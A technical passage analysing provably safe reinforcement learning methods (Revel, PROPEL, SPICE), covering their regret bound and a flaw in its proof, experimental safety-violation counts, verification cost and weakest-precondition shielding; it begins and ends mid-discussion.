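To check for this failure, the log should record at each replacement whether the current state was in φ′. Without this record, an unbroken series of interventions that starts at the replacement is a warning sign. It can mean that the state is outside φ′ and the monitor rejects every action the network proposes because none leads back into φ′ in one step. The log should also record what share of the old invariant lies in the new one, which can be estimated by sampling states. A falling share means that the network is losing room to explore, even if every replacement was safe.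 The engineer can then reject any shield whose invariant leaves out states that the trained policy regularly visits.

Each of Revel's projections verifies the new shield against the same worst-case model, so the fifth shield has as strong a proof as the first. Shields built from data do not necessarily keep the same strength of proof across updates. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use recorded transitions to estimate a set of states that an agent is unlikely to leave, and they enlarge the shield as more data arrives. Their confidence bound applies to a set chosen in advance. If an algorithm searches the same data for a suitable set, it may select one that looks safe only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore call the result a candidate until a separate argument certifies it, and they do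 not claim that their proof covers repeated updates during learning.

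## Whether the loop arrives at a good policy

Revel's safety proofs hold even if the network learns nothing or each new shield performs worse than the last, so good performance needs a separate argument. Anderson and colleagues offer a theorem that bounds how much worse the shields are, on average, than the best verified program. The theorem needs much stronger assumptions than the safety proofs do, and one step in its published proof is wrong.

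### Improving a program without differentiating it

The lift, update and projection steps together are a form of mirror descent, which Anderson describes as a way to optimize when gradients are difficult to compute directly. A program with if-then tests may have no gradient, so mirror descent takes the gradient step in a larger space of policies, where gradients exist, and then moves to the nearest program.

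Suppose a program can only apply one constant acceleration, c, while a network can apply c₁ at low speeds and c₂ at high speeds. The cost, invented for this example, is

J = (c₁ − 3)² + 3(c₂ − 1)².

The programs are the points where c₁ = c₂, and the program nearest to any network is the average of its two accelerations. With a step size of 1/8, one loop starting from the program c = 1 works as follows:

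1. Lift copies the program into the network, which gives (1, 1).
2. The gradient there is (−4, 0), so the update moves the network to (1.5, 1).
3. Projection takes the average, which gives the program c = 1.25.

The next two loops give 1.375 and 1.4375. The sequence approaches the best constant acceleration, 1.5, which has a cost of 3, even though no step differentiated the program.

Distilling a fully trained network gives a worse program. The best network is (3, 1), and the nearest program to it is c = 2, which has a cost of 4. Frequent projection does better because it measures each gradient close to the current program. If the network trained fully in every loop, every projection would return c = 2. Revel's experiments fall between full training and the single gradient step per projection that the theorem assumes. On most tasks, the network trained for about 20,000 time steps per projection.

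Mirror descent also allows other measures of distance. Each comes from a smooth convex function R through the formula

D(u, v) = R(u) − R(v) − ⟨∇R(v), u − v⟩,

known as a Bregman divergence. Choosing R(u) = ½‖u‖² gives half the squared distance, and the method is then ordinary gradient descent followed by projection. Verma and colleagues mainly used this choice.

### Repeated projection in car racing

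Verma and colleagues' version of this cycle, called PROPEL, makes no safety checks. Its mixed policy is the sum

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where π is the program, f the network and λ a weight between 0 and 1. A small λ keeps the mixed policy close to the program, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy but adds some bias.

They tested PROPEL on five tracks in the TORCS racing simulator, with 25 random seeds per track. The gradients came from DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that trains a network to output a single action for each state. DDPG was also a baseline, trained for 600 episodes per track. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of seeds in which the car crashed. A dash means the car crashed in more than half of the seeds.

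| Track | Starting program | DDPG network | VIPER tree | PROPEL tree | PROPEL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 312.9 (0%) | 78.8 (24%) | 83.6 (24%) | 78.3 (4%) | 93.7 (4%) |
| E-Road | 322.6 (0%) | 89.7 (28%) | 87.5 (28%) | 79.4 (4%) | 119.2 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244.2 (0%) | 101.1 (40%) | 110.6 (40%) | 109.8 (16%) | 147.3 (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340.3 (0%) | – (68%) | – (68%) | 118.8 (24%) | 124.6 (16%) |
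| Alpine-2 | 402.9 (0%) | – (92%) | – (92%) | 236.0 (36%) | 256.6 (16%) |

VIPER distils a trained network once, so its column gives the closest comparison for judging whether repeated projection helps. PROPEL's trees were faster than VIPER's on every track, though by less than a second on Aalborg, and crashed less often. VIPER's crash rates equal DDPG's, presumably because its trees imitate DDPG's networks. On a pendulum task, PROPEL's trees scored −139, compared with −394 for VIPER and −133 for DDPG.

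The programs also transferred better to new tracks. There are 20 ways to train on one of the five tracks and test on another. PROPEL's programs completed a lap with at least half of the seeds in 10 of these cases, and DDPG's networks did so in 2.

But the repeated projections explain only part of PROPEL's advantage. PROPEL started from a slow handwritten controller that never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started it from DDPG networks instead, its trees crashed in 68% of seeds on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, the same rates as DDPG. On the hardest tracks, PROPEL's advantage therefore depended on the handwritten start. PROPEL's crashes also show that projecting a policy onto programs does not make it safe unless a verifier checks the programs.

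### The regret bound

Regret is the extra cost of the policies that a learner produces, compared with the best policy available. For Revel, the theorem gives

E[ (1/T) Σ J(g_t) ] − J(g*) = O( σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ ).

On the left, g₁ to g_T are the shields from successive loops, and g* is the best program in the class that satisfies the safety requirement. E averages over the randomness in training. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

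- T is the number of loops. (It is unrelated to the T steps that the safety proofs cover.)
- σ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimates.
- ε is the largest distance between the program that projection returns and the true nearest safe program.
- β is the sampling bias, meaning the error that would remain in the gradient estimate even after averaging over many samples.
- L limits how fast the gradient of J changes from one policy to another.
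- ζ is the intervention rate, an upper bound on the probability that the shield acts in place of the network.

The O hides constant factors, so nobody can calculate an actual cost from this formula. The bound also covers only the shields, without their networks, and applies to their average rather than to the last shield.

A longer formula, from Verma and colleagues' analysis of PROPEL, shows where the terms come from. With squared distance it is

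D²/(ηT) + εD/η + η(σ² + K²) + bD,

where η is the learning rate, D the greatest distance between two programs, K a limit on how fast J changes and b the total bias of the gradient. With a small η, the learner needs many loops to cover the distance D, and projection errors are large compared with each step. With a large η, noise has more effect. A suitable η balances these effects and gives σ√(1/T + ε). The bias pushes in a wrong direction at any learning rate. For Revel, Anderson and colleagues estimate b as β + Lζ.

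Suppose σ, L and all the hidden constants equal 1, β is 0, ε is 0.01 and the shield acts in 20% of steps.

| Loops | σ√(1/T + ε) | Lζ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The total stays above 0.30 however many loops follow, because β and Lζ do not depend on T and the projection error keeps the first term above σ√ε. Reducing interventions to 2% would lower this limit to 0.12. Frequent intervention therefore weakens the theorem's guarantee, although an actual run may do much better than the upper bound. With five loops, as in Revel's experiments, the first term is also still large.

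One reviewer of Anderson and colleagues' paper asked how often the network's action runs, a figure that would have given an estimate of ζ. Anderson's later evaluation of the same ten tasks does not report this figure, so the size of the Lζ term in those experiments is unknown.

### The error in the proof

The term Lζ comes from a lemma about the gradient. In a simplified form, the policy gradient theorem states that the gradient of J is the average, over the states and actions of a run, of

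X = ∇ log π(a | s) × Q(s, a).

The first factor, called the score, is the direction of change that makes action a more probable. Q(s, a) is the long-run cost after taking that action. Let Z be 1 when the network acts and 0 when the shield acts. Revel's update uses only the steps where the network acts, so the lemma compares E[ZX] with the full gradient, E[X].

The published proof splits the average into two parts:

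E[ZX] = E[Z] E[X] + Cov(Z, X).

It then bounds the covariance by c√B, where B is larger than the variance of any component of X and c is a constant. This gives

bias < c√B + ζ(J₀ + DL),

where J₀ is the size of the gradient at one reference policy and D is now the diameter of the whole policy space. The proof concludes that the bias is O(Lζ). That does not follow, because c√B does not shrink with ζ. Even if the shield never acted, the inequality would allow a bias of c√B. The error is in the appendix of the 2020 paper and again in Anderson's dissertation of 2023.

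A direct argument avoids the covariance. The difference between the two gradients is

E[X] − E[ZX] = E[(1 − Z)X].

The factor 1 − Z is zero whenever the network acts, so only interventions contribute to this average. If X has length at most M, the average has length at most M × E[1 − Z], which is at most Mζ. With M = 10 and interventions in 1% of steps, the bias is at most 0.1. The regret bound therefore still holds with Mζ in place of Lζ.

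M is also more suitable than L, which measures how fast the gradient changes, not how large it is. If the gradient were the same for every policy, L would be zero, but leaving out the shield's steps could still bias the estimate.

However, M may be large. To keep X bounded, Anderson assumes that every action the policy can take has a probability density above some δ. He then states that the gradient of the logarithm is at most one, but the slope of log x at x = δ is 1/δ. If δ = 0.01, the logarithm can multiply the gradient by up to 100.

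### How the network affects the monitor

The lemma and its repair both assume that the network gets no gradient from a step in which the shield acts. But the network affects how often the shield acts. At 0.9 m/s, the monitor rejects any acceleration above 0.9 m/s². With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, it rejects 42% of proposals when the network outputs 0.8 and 50% when the network outputs 0.9. E[ZX] leaves out the effect of those extra interventions, which the true gradient includes.

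When proposals are random and their score is bounded, this omission is also at most a constant times ζ, because it too comes only from steps where the shield acts. Without noise, this argument does not work, because the policy's action jumps where the monitor starts rejecting proposals. Revel's code builds on an implementation of DDPG, whose policy is deterministic and so has no score. The lemma therefore does not directly describe the updates in the experiments.

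Markgraf and colleagues show that the exact gradient of a corrected policy requires differentiating through the safety layer. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by multiplying the usual gradient by

∂(executed action) / ∂(proposed action).

For Revel, this factor is 1 where the monitor accepts the proposal and 0 where the shield acts. The factor still doesn't account for the jump between these two cases. The technique works better with safety layers that adjust an unsafe action than with ones that replace it.

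*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* obtains a performance guarantee differently, by treating the safety filter as part of the environment and keeping the same filter after deployment. The learner therefore doesn't need an approximation that ignores the filter's interventions. Revel could do the same between projections, but each new shield would change the environment.

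### Assumptions that Revel's policies do not meet

The theorem assumes that the neurosymbolic policies form a vector space, so adding two of them or multiplying one by any number gives another. PROPEL's mixed policies form a vector space if the programs and the networks each do, because the sum of two such policies is again a program plus a network. Revel's policies switch between a program and a network, and they do not form a vector space. Every vector space contains zero, which for the cart is the policy that never accelerates or brakes. Under that policy, disturbances could add 0.01 m/s at every step until the cart broke the limit, so it cannot be one of Revel's safe policies.

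The theorem also assumes that the same space is bounded, which means there is a limit to how far apart two policies can be. A vector space that contains any policy other than zero also contains every multiple of that policy, so it has no such limit. The two assumptions therefore contradict each other in every case of interest. Using a bounded convex set inside a larger vector space would avoid the contradiction, but the proof would need to be reworked.

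Convexity is harder to repair. A cost is convex if the average of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their two costs. For the cart, the controllers 0.5 − v and 0.7 − 0.8v are both safe. The cost in this example is the negative of the speed after two steps from rest, without disturbances. The two controllers reach 0.0950 and 0.1344 m/s, which average 0.1147. The averaged controller, 0.6 − 0.9v, reaches only 0.1146, so its cost is higher than the average. Convexity therefore fails even for linear controllers on a linear system, though by a tiny amount here.

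The failure is serious when there are two good routes. In Revel's "obstacle2" task, a robot has to go around a square region in the middle of its path. Turning left and turning right work equally well, but the average of the two policies drives straight ahead into the region. The cost is not convex if it includes a large penalty for entering the region. Even without that penalty, the set of safe programs is not convex, and the proof needs both to be convex.

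Verma and colleagues suggest making the set of programs convex by choosing among them at random. With Revel, this is safe if the robot chooses once, at the start of each run, but not if it chooses again at every step, because the turns could cancel out and take it into the obstacle. Projection would also have to produce several programs, with a probability for each, instead of a single shield.

The theorem also takes the projection error ε as given. For PROPEL, Verma and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that more recorded runs make this error smaller. Ignoring constant factors, their result requires about 56,000 runs per projection for an error of 0.01 with five loops, 100-step episodes and 95% confidence. Revel's entire training on the road task could consist of as few as 1,000 runs. Revel's projection can also place a cut badly or verify a box that is too small. More data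 cannot correct either problem, and no proof bounds the resulting error.

### Using the bound in practice

Since Revel's tasks do not meet these assumptions, the theorem does not guarantee that a run will reach a good policy. It is more useful as a list of possible causes when performance stops improving. An engineer can measure the intervention rate, the imitation distance after each projection and the spread of repeated gradient estimates. If the shield acts in a third of all steps, more loops are unlikely to help much, but a penalty on interventions or a shield with a larger invariant might. If interventions are rare but the imitation distance stays high, improving the projection is a better use of effort.

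The formula also suggests that improving the shield can help learning. A larger invariant lets the monitor accept more of the network's proposals, which lowers ζ for the same network. But ζ may not fall during training. A network that learns to keep the cart at 0.99 m/s may trigger the monitor more often than a slower one did, so an engineer has to keep measuring ζ.

The theorem compares Revel's shields only with the best safe program, so it does not show that each shield improves on the previous one, or that updating shields beats keeping the first. Another comment in the reviews of Anderson and colleagues' paper was that a static shield seemed to outperform Revel on mountain-car, contrary to the theorem. Anderson's dissertation reports the opposite for that task, with Revel well ahead. Neither result could contradict the theorem, because it does not compare Revel with a static shield.

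Because the bound applies to an average, the last shield may be worse than an earlier one. An engineer can run each verified shield for some test episodes, record its cost and keep the one with the lowest cost. The comparison should include the neurosymbolic policies, since the theorem does not cover their cost.

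## Measured results: safety violations, performance and computing time

The case for updating the shield depends on experiments, because the regret theorem doesn't settle whether it is worth the effort. Anderson and colleagues ran theirs in 2020 on ten simulated control tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What it must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | rock back and forth to climb the hill on the right | going over the crest on the left |
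| pendulum | hold a pendulum upright | swinging too fast |
| acc (adaptive cruise control) | follow another car closely | hitting it |
| road, noisy-road | reach the end of a straight road | breaking the speed limit |
| road-2d, noisy-road-2d | reach a destination in the plane | breaking the speed limit |
| obstacle | reach a goal | a region beside the direct route |
| obstacle2 | reach a goal | a region across the direct route |
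| car-racing | drive round a region and return to the start | entering the region |

They trained with five random seeds per task, in most tasks for 100,000 time steps, and Revel produced five new shields in each run. They compared it with three other methods:

- DDPG, the algorithm behind Revel's own network updates, ran without a monitor or a shield.
- Constrained policy optimization (CPO) chooses network updates that should keep a separate safety cost below a threshold.
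- The static shield kept the first program and invariant throughout training. The network and monitor worked as in Revel, but there was no projection.

DDPG and CPO show how often an agent breaks the safety requirement without a safety proof. The static shield has the same kind of proof as Revel, so comparing the two shows what updating the shield adds.

### Safety violations

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety requirement in eight of the ten tasks. The highest average for a single task was 4,956 violations per run with DDPG and 9,906 with CPO. If those runs lasted 100,000 steps and each unsafe step counted once, DDPG spent about 5% of its training steps in unsafe states and CPO about 10%.

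CPO missed even its own, weaker safety target. Anderson and colleagues used the implementation from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of test environments and algorithms, and lowered the allowed average safety cost per episode from the standard 25 to 1. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, that limit still permits about 1,000 violations over 1,000 episodes, but CPO averaged 8,526 on noisy-road. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) suggest in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* that methods of this kind may need many unsafe steps before they learn to predict accurately which actions are unsafe.

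The published table has no column for Revel, so the experiments compare measured violations for DDPG and CPO with a zero that Anderson and colleagues deduced for Revel. One reviewer of their paper had asked for Revel's violation count, adding that it should presumably be zero everywhere. Zero does follow from the proofs, but only if the handmade worst-case model, P#, contains everything the simulator can do, and only for the number of steps the proofs cover. A programming error in P# or in the monitor could break the guarantee without anyone noticing. Printing the count would have taken almost no effort and would have tested both.

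The deduction is fairly safe in these tasks because the researchers knew the simulator's equations when they wrote P#. Nobody has such equations for a real car, so simulator results provide little evidence about whether a handmade model would cover a real machine's behavior.

Without the proofs, measuring zero violations would not have been enough to establish safety. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six decision-tree policies for cart-pole, all with nearly the highest possible score. The score reflects safety, since the agent earns a point for every step until it enters an unsafe state. Yet the verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. For another, König and colleagues sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to a violation. A test of 1,000 random episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance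 of including such a state.

### The same baseline in two papers

The 2022 SPICE paper, which shares three of Revel's four authors, tested a method that learns its model of the environment from data. It used tasks with the same names as Revel's and again included CPO as a baseline, but CPO's violation counts were very different. On mountain-car, CPO's count was 3.6 in the 2020 Revel paper and 2,374 in the SPICE paper. On noisy-road, the counts were 8,526 and 0, respectively.

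For the 2022 paper, the researchers switched from Safety Gym's version of CPO to the original code, increased the number of seeds from five to nine, and stopped each run after 48 hours. Longer runs could explain the rise on mountain-car and shorter runs the fall on noisy-road, but neither could explain both. The implementation, its safety threshold or details of the tasks must also have mattered, and the published figures don't show which.

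The figure of 8,526 safety violations for CPO on noisy-road therefore applies to one set-up only. The same is true of any claim that a new method reduces violations by a certain percentage compared with CPO, because the percentage depends on how often CPO violated safety in that set-up. Both papers did find that CPO violated the requirement in eight of the ten tasks, although not in the same eight.

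### Performance against a static shield

Revel performed better than the static shield on four tasks, by a wide margin on noisy-road and mountain-car. It had no advantage on the other six. Small differences are hard to detect with five seeds per task, so the two wide margins are the most useful evidence that updating the shield can improve performance.

The reviewer who thought the static shield did better on mountain-car may have misread the graphs. The graphs show costs, where many readers in this field expect rewards, and another reviewer complained that they had no axis labels. The figures may also have changed before publication.

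Plots of individual runs show how a static shield can limit an agent's performance. In a task with an obstacle, the agent with the static shield turned away from the unsafe region earlier than the agent trained with Revel, and so took a longer route. In the cruise-control task, the agent first accelerates to close the gap and then brakes to avoid a collision. With the static shield, it began braking farther from the lead car, which worsens performance because the task is to follow closely. As with the vehicle that had to stop before a wall, the first shield's small invariant kept the network away from states that the updated shields allowed.

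The plots illustrate this effect in single runs and don't measure its size. The effect matters only where a good policy must pass close to unsafe states. Wang and Zhu point out that in the obstacle task, the unsafe region lies to one side and affects the agent only during exploration. A trained agent can take the direct route without going near it, so a cautious shield may barely reduce its final performance.

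### Attempts to repeat the results

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) tested Revel again in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, as one of five baselines for a new method called DMPS. They used a larger set of 13 tasks. The other baselines included CPO and MPS (model predictive shielding), which simulates a backup policy before each action to check that the agent could still reach a safe state. DMPS achieved higher returns (total reward per episode) than every baseline. It also used its shield 76% less often than MPS, which Banerjee and colleagues call the next best baseline, so Revel apparently relied on its shield more than MPS did overall.

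For the method of Anderson and colleagues, the results website Wizwand lists average numbers of shield interventions per episode, probably taken from this comparison:

| Task | Interventions per episode |
|---|---|
| road-2d | 0 |
| road | 0.8 |
| obstacle | 4 |
| mountain-car | 4 |
| obstacle2 | 33.8 |

If the episodes lasted between 100 and 200 steps, as in the 2020 experiments, the shield acted in 2% to 4% of steps on obstacle and mountain-car and in 17% to 34% on obstacle2. These figures give a rough estimate of ζ, the intervention rate, which the 2020 paper did not report. The bias that interventions add to the network's updates would be negligible on the road tasks but could be large enough to affect learning on obstacle2.

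This rerun is not fully independent, because Isil Dillig is an author of both papers. Wang and Zhu used six of the 2020 paper's ten tasks but ran SPICE on them instead of Revel. König and colleagues describe Revel as related work but do not run it. No group without a Revel author appears to have repeated the comparison with a static shield, so the evidence that updating the shield improves performance still comes mainly from the original five seeds.

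### Computing time

Building new shields took about 87% of the total time on eight of the ten tasks and under 10% on the other two. On noisy-road-2d it took 25,514 seconds, or about 85 minutes for each of the five shields. The longest time Anderson and colleagues report is 27,818 seconds (7.7 hours), for the obstacle task.

A reviewer asked how this compares with a static shield, and asked again after reading the authors' reply. A static shield needs no new proofs during training, so if its network updates take equally long, the percentages suggest that a run on the eight compute-heavy tasks would finish in about an eighth of the time. Revel performed no better than the static shield on six tasks. At least four of these must be among the eight compute-heavy ones, so the extra computation did not improve performance there.

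Where shield building takes 87% of the time, making it ten times faster would shorten the whole run by about 78%, compared with only about 12% for the same speedup to the network updates.

On a physical vehicle, driving 100,000 steps at ten steps per second would take 2.8 hours, while computing the shields for a task like noisy-road-2d takes seven hours. The vehicle could wait during each projection, which would more than triple the length of the run, or keep training with the old shield. If it keeps training, the new shield will imitate a network that is 85 minutes out of date, which affects performance but not safety.

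Those 85 minutes are almost three times the half hour in which 2020 verifiers failed to handle a single network. Revel's advantage is that it needs only five new shields per run instead of a proof after every network update. Using a verified network as the shield would, in principle, also require only five successful proofs, but the experiments don't compare the two designs with the same time budget.

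Some methods without proofs are slower than Revel, which takes hours. In their 2022 experiments, Anderson and colleagues tried MPC-RCE, which plans with a learned model, on the same ten benchmarks. It averaged only 162 episodes in two days, so they left it out of their results. Wang and Zhu dropped CRABS, which trains a neural network as a safety certificate, because it completed about ten episodes a day.

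### More state variables

Noisy-road-2d has four state variables, two for the vehicle's position and two for its velocity. Many robots have far more, and a reviewer worried that a shield made of linear pieces would then need very many regions. The verifier's work can grow too, since dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes for four variables and 100 million for eight. If the time for a shield grew in the same proportion, 85 minutes would become 1.6 years. This estimate is pessimistic because a verifier can avoid most of the work by splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

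König and colleagues measured the same difficulty more recently. Their verifier follows sets of states through a decision tree one time step at a time. When a box of states overlaps several leaves, the verifier cuts it into pieces, because each leaf gives a different action. These pieces may be cut again at the next step. The verifier discards duplicates and any box that lies inside another with the same action, but the number of boxes can still grow until the memory is full.

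When this verifier is combined with further training, the program traces the violation behind each failed proof back to the states that led to it and starts half of the new training episodes there. On cart-pole, which has four state variables, this raised the average number of steps with a proof from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no policy reached the required 200. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs, compared with 26 when training ignored the counterexamples.

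On a continuous version of mountain-car, which has two state variables, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof covering all 200 steps. But the two tasks differ in more than the number of variables. The mountain-car proof shows that the car reaches its goal in time, and for this task König and colleagues also divided the starting positions into 16,384 intervals and used zonotopes instead of axis-aligned boxes. They attribute their method's limits to both the number of state variables and the size of the policy.

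Revel's shields have only a few regions, so each proof has fewer cases than a proof for a large decision tree. But Revel needs many proofs to find one shield, while König and colleagues need one for each candidate policy. The type of proof also matters. Zhu and colleagues used polynomial invariants instead of boxes and built shields for systems with up to 18 state variables in about 20 minutes or less. These results suggest that an engineer with a larger system should time the first shield's proof before planning a run that depends on five more, though they don't give a fixed limit on the number of variables.

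### What to record

Anyone who tests a system like Revel should record five quantities, several of which the 2020 paper leaves out.

- *Safety violations.* The count should cover every method, including the one with a proof, and come with the number of steps and seeds. For a baseline such as CPO, the report should also name the implementation and the safety threshold, since the counts from 2020 and 2022 cannot be compared without them.

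- *Intervention rate.* The log should give a separate figure for each shield. On the six tasks that Wang and Zhu took from earlier work, their own shield acted in 3% to 26% of steps and SPICE's in 0% to 78%. A low rate is good news only if the shield catches the unsafe actions. The 0% was for SPICE on pendulum, a task on which it had 1,211 violations in its own paper. The rate also doesn't show how much each intervention costs. Banerjee and colleagues define a measure for this called recovery regret. In each state where the backup policy acts, it takes the best return available from that state and subtracts the best return still available after the backup action. The average counts all other states as zero. Nobody knows the best returns exactly, so in practice an engineer has to estimate them, for example with a trained critic.

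- *Model containment.* The log should include the result of the test described earlier, which checks at every step whether the real next state was inside P#. Wang and Zhu run such a test on each new batch of data and learn a new model only when it fails.

- *Return compared with a static shield.* Both methods should start from the same shield and use the same seeds. A comparison after equal numbers of steps shows whether updating the shield helps the agent learn from limited experience. A comparison after equal computing time shows whether the proofs were worth their cost. Results for matched pairs are more informative than two averages. König and colleagues, for example, report that after three rounds, training on counterexamples led to more verified steps in 26 of 48 pairs and fewer in 5, with the rest equal or impossible to rank. They also give the return, which fell from 496 to 423 on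 cart-pole by the end of training as the proofs grew longer.

- *Verification time.* The log should separate this from the time for network updates and list it for each shield, along with memory use and failed attempts. When a verifier runs out of time or memory, the number of steps it had already proved is a lower bound, and König and colleagues report it as one. Leaving such runs out would make the verifier look faster and more reliable than it is.

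## Working without a known model of the environment

Engineers sometimes cannot write the worst-case model, P#, by hand, for example when a robot must work on an unmeasured floor or control a process with unknown equations. The agent then has to learn the model from experience. A verifier can still prove a shield safe, but the proof covers only the learned model. If the real system does something the model did not predict, the agent may enter an unsafe state, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The agent also has no data before its first action, and therefore no model for checking that action.

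SPICE (Symbolic Preconditions for Constrained Exploration), which Anderson and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns the model and the policy together:

1. Run a random network in the real environment without a shield, and record every state, action and next state.
2. Fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Train the network inside this model.
4. Run the trained network in the real environment behind a shield computed from the model.
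5. Add the new records to the old ones and return to step 2.

In the experiments, each model update followed ten real episodes, and the network trained on 70 simulated episodes between updates. The model only has to predict one step ahead, and it can learn to do this from safe steps.

SPICE has no verified backup program and no invariant. At every time step, its shield takes the current state and the network's proposed action and does three things. It replaces the learned model near that state with a linear one,

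next state = A × state + B × action + c + Δ,

where A, B and c come from the slope of the learned model, and each component of Δ is an unknown error between −ε and ε. It then works out which sequences of five actions keep the next five states safe for every possible error. Finally, it selects the sequence whose first action is closest to the network's proposal. The agent executes only that first action, and the shield repeats the calculation at the next step.

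### Working backwards from a speed limit

The calculation uses weakest preconditions, which Edsger Dijkstra developed for reasoning about programs. The weakest precondition of a requirement on a program's output is the least restrictive condition on the input that guarantees the requirement is met. If a program returns x + 1 and the output must be above 0, the weakest precondition is x > −1. In SPICE, the program is the linear model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

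Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that moves like the cart in the earlier examples. Its speed changes from v to v + 0.1a, plus or minus 0.01 m/s, and must not exceed 1 m/s. The car is travelling at 0.9 m/s and the shield looks two steps ahead:

1. The requirement is v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1.
2. The highest possible v₂ is v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01. Substituting this gives v₁ ≤ 1 and v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01 ≤ 1.
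3. The highest possible v₁ is 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01. Substituting this gives 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.
4. The conditions simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8.

Suppose the network proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s². The SPICE paper says the shield reduces it to 0.8 m/s². This is correct only if the car cannot brake, because a₁ is then at least 0 and a₀ can be at most 0.8. If the car can brake, the nearest safe action is 0.9 m/s², because an acceleration of −0.1 m/s² in the next step then satisfies both conditions.

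Revel's monitor has the same limit of 0.9 m/s² at this speed, but it would replace the proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² with the shield's braking of 0.4 m/s², while SPICE lowers the proposal by only 0.1 m/s². With the five-step horizon used in the experiments, the running totals of the accelerations must stay below 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 m/s². A car with brakes could then still choose 0.9 m/s² in the first step, but a car that cannot brake could accelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s².

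Because all the conditions are linear and the squared distance to the proposed action is quadratic, finding the nearest safe action is a quadratic programming problem. Standard solvers can solve such problems fast enough to run at every time step.

Obstacles complicate the calculation. The free space around a square obstacle consists of four regions, one beyond each side. A robot could be in any of the four at each of the next five steps, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. SPICE instead requires the robot to stay in one region for all five steps and solves one quadratic program per region. This excludes some safe sequences, but the regions overlap near the corners of the obstacle, so the robot can switch regions there.

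### What SPICE guarantees

Let δ_M be the largest probability that a real step ends more than ε away from the model's prediction. The main safety theorem states that after i steps within the horizon, the agent is still in a safe state with probability at least

(1 − δ_M)^i.

The shield's calculation is correct as long as every prediction holds, and each prediction holds with probability at least 1 − δ_M. The theorem has three conditions:

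- The bound δ_M applies to every state and action, including ones the agent has never tried.
- The linear model, with its error Δ, contains the learned model's predictions for every state that the agent could reach within the horizon.
- A safe sequence of actions exists whenever the shield looks for one.

To find out how accurate the model must be, set the probability of staying safe for H steps equal to the target, 1 − δ:

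(1 − δ_M)^H = 1 − δ, so δ_M = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H).

For a 1% chance of failure over five steps, δ_M can be at most about 0.002. The formula printed in the SPICE paper, 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H − 1), gives 0.98 instead. With a model that is wrong in 98% of steps, the theorem guarantees five safe steps with a probability of about two in a billion. The formula derived here is therefore the better one for choosing an accuracy target.

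Five steps are also a small part of training. If the conditions hold throughout a 100-step episode, a δ_M of 0.002 guarantees safety with a probability of only 82%. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, δ_M must be about 0.0001 for one episode and about one in ten million for 100,000 steps. Such low error rates are hard to establish from data. By the rule applied earlier to a handmade P#, n independent steps without an error show only that the error rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After ten episodes of 100 steps, that bound is 0.003, which is too high even for the five-step target. The agent may still be much safer than the theorem guarantees, since a wrong prediction far from the limit does no harm.

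The safety guarantee starts with the second policy. The first runs without a shield, and the SPICE paper's definition of safe exploration explicitly exempts it. On a physical machine, someone would have to supervise the first policy's episodes or drive the machine by hand. Anderson and colleagues suggest that future work could start from a conservative model and refine it.

### SPICE's safety violations

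The 2022 experiments compared SPICE, CPO and a learned safety critic on Revel's ten tasks, with nine seeds each. The critic is a neural network that estimates the long-run risk of each action. If it rates a proposed action as too risky, the algorithm draws another. The critic replaced SPICE's shield inside the same training loop, so those two methods differ only in their safety layer. The table gives the average number of violations during training. None of the methods had any violations on road or noisy-road.

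| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| acc | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| car-racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| mountain-car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| noisy-road-2d | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| obstacle2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| road-2d | 103 | 64 | 41 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO on average. They divided CPO's count by SPICE's for each of these eight tasks and took the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 9.48. The mean is this high largely because CPO had about 396 times as many violations as SPICE on mountain-car and 354 times as many on obstacle. Without these two tasks, the mean ratio is about 2.8, which corresponds to 64% fewer violations. In total across all eight tasks, SPICE had 4,607 violations and CPO had 13,727, so SPICE had 66% fewer.

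The advantage over the safety critic depends even more on those two tasks. The mean ratio is 3.77 with them and about 1.1 without them. The critic had fewer violations on acc, car-racing and obstacle2. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is because the linear model may be too inaccurate on these tasks, and because the critic can learn to recognise danger more than five steps ahead.

Revel's proofs rule out violations on the same ten tasks, so SPICE's 4,607 violations result from not having P#. SPICE's returns were close to CPO's on most tasks and about the same as the critic's. SPICE's performance theorem adds two terms for model error to Revel's regret bound and relies on the same faulty lemma.

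### Why looking further ahead can cause more violations

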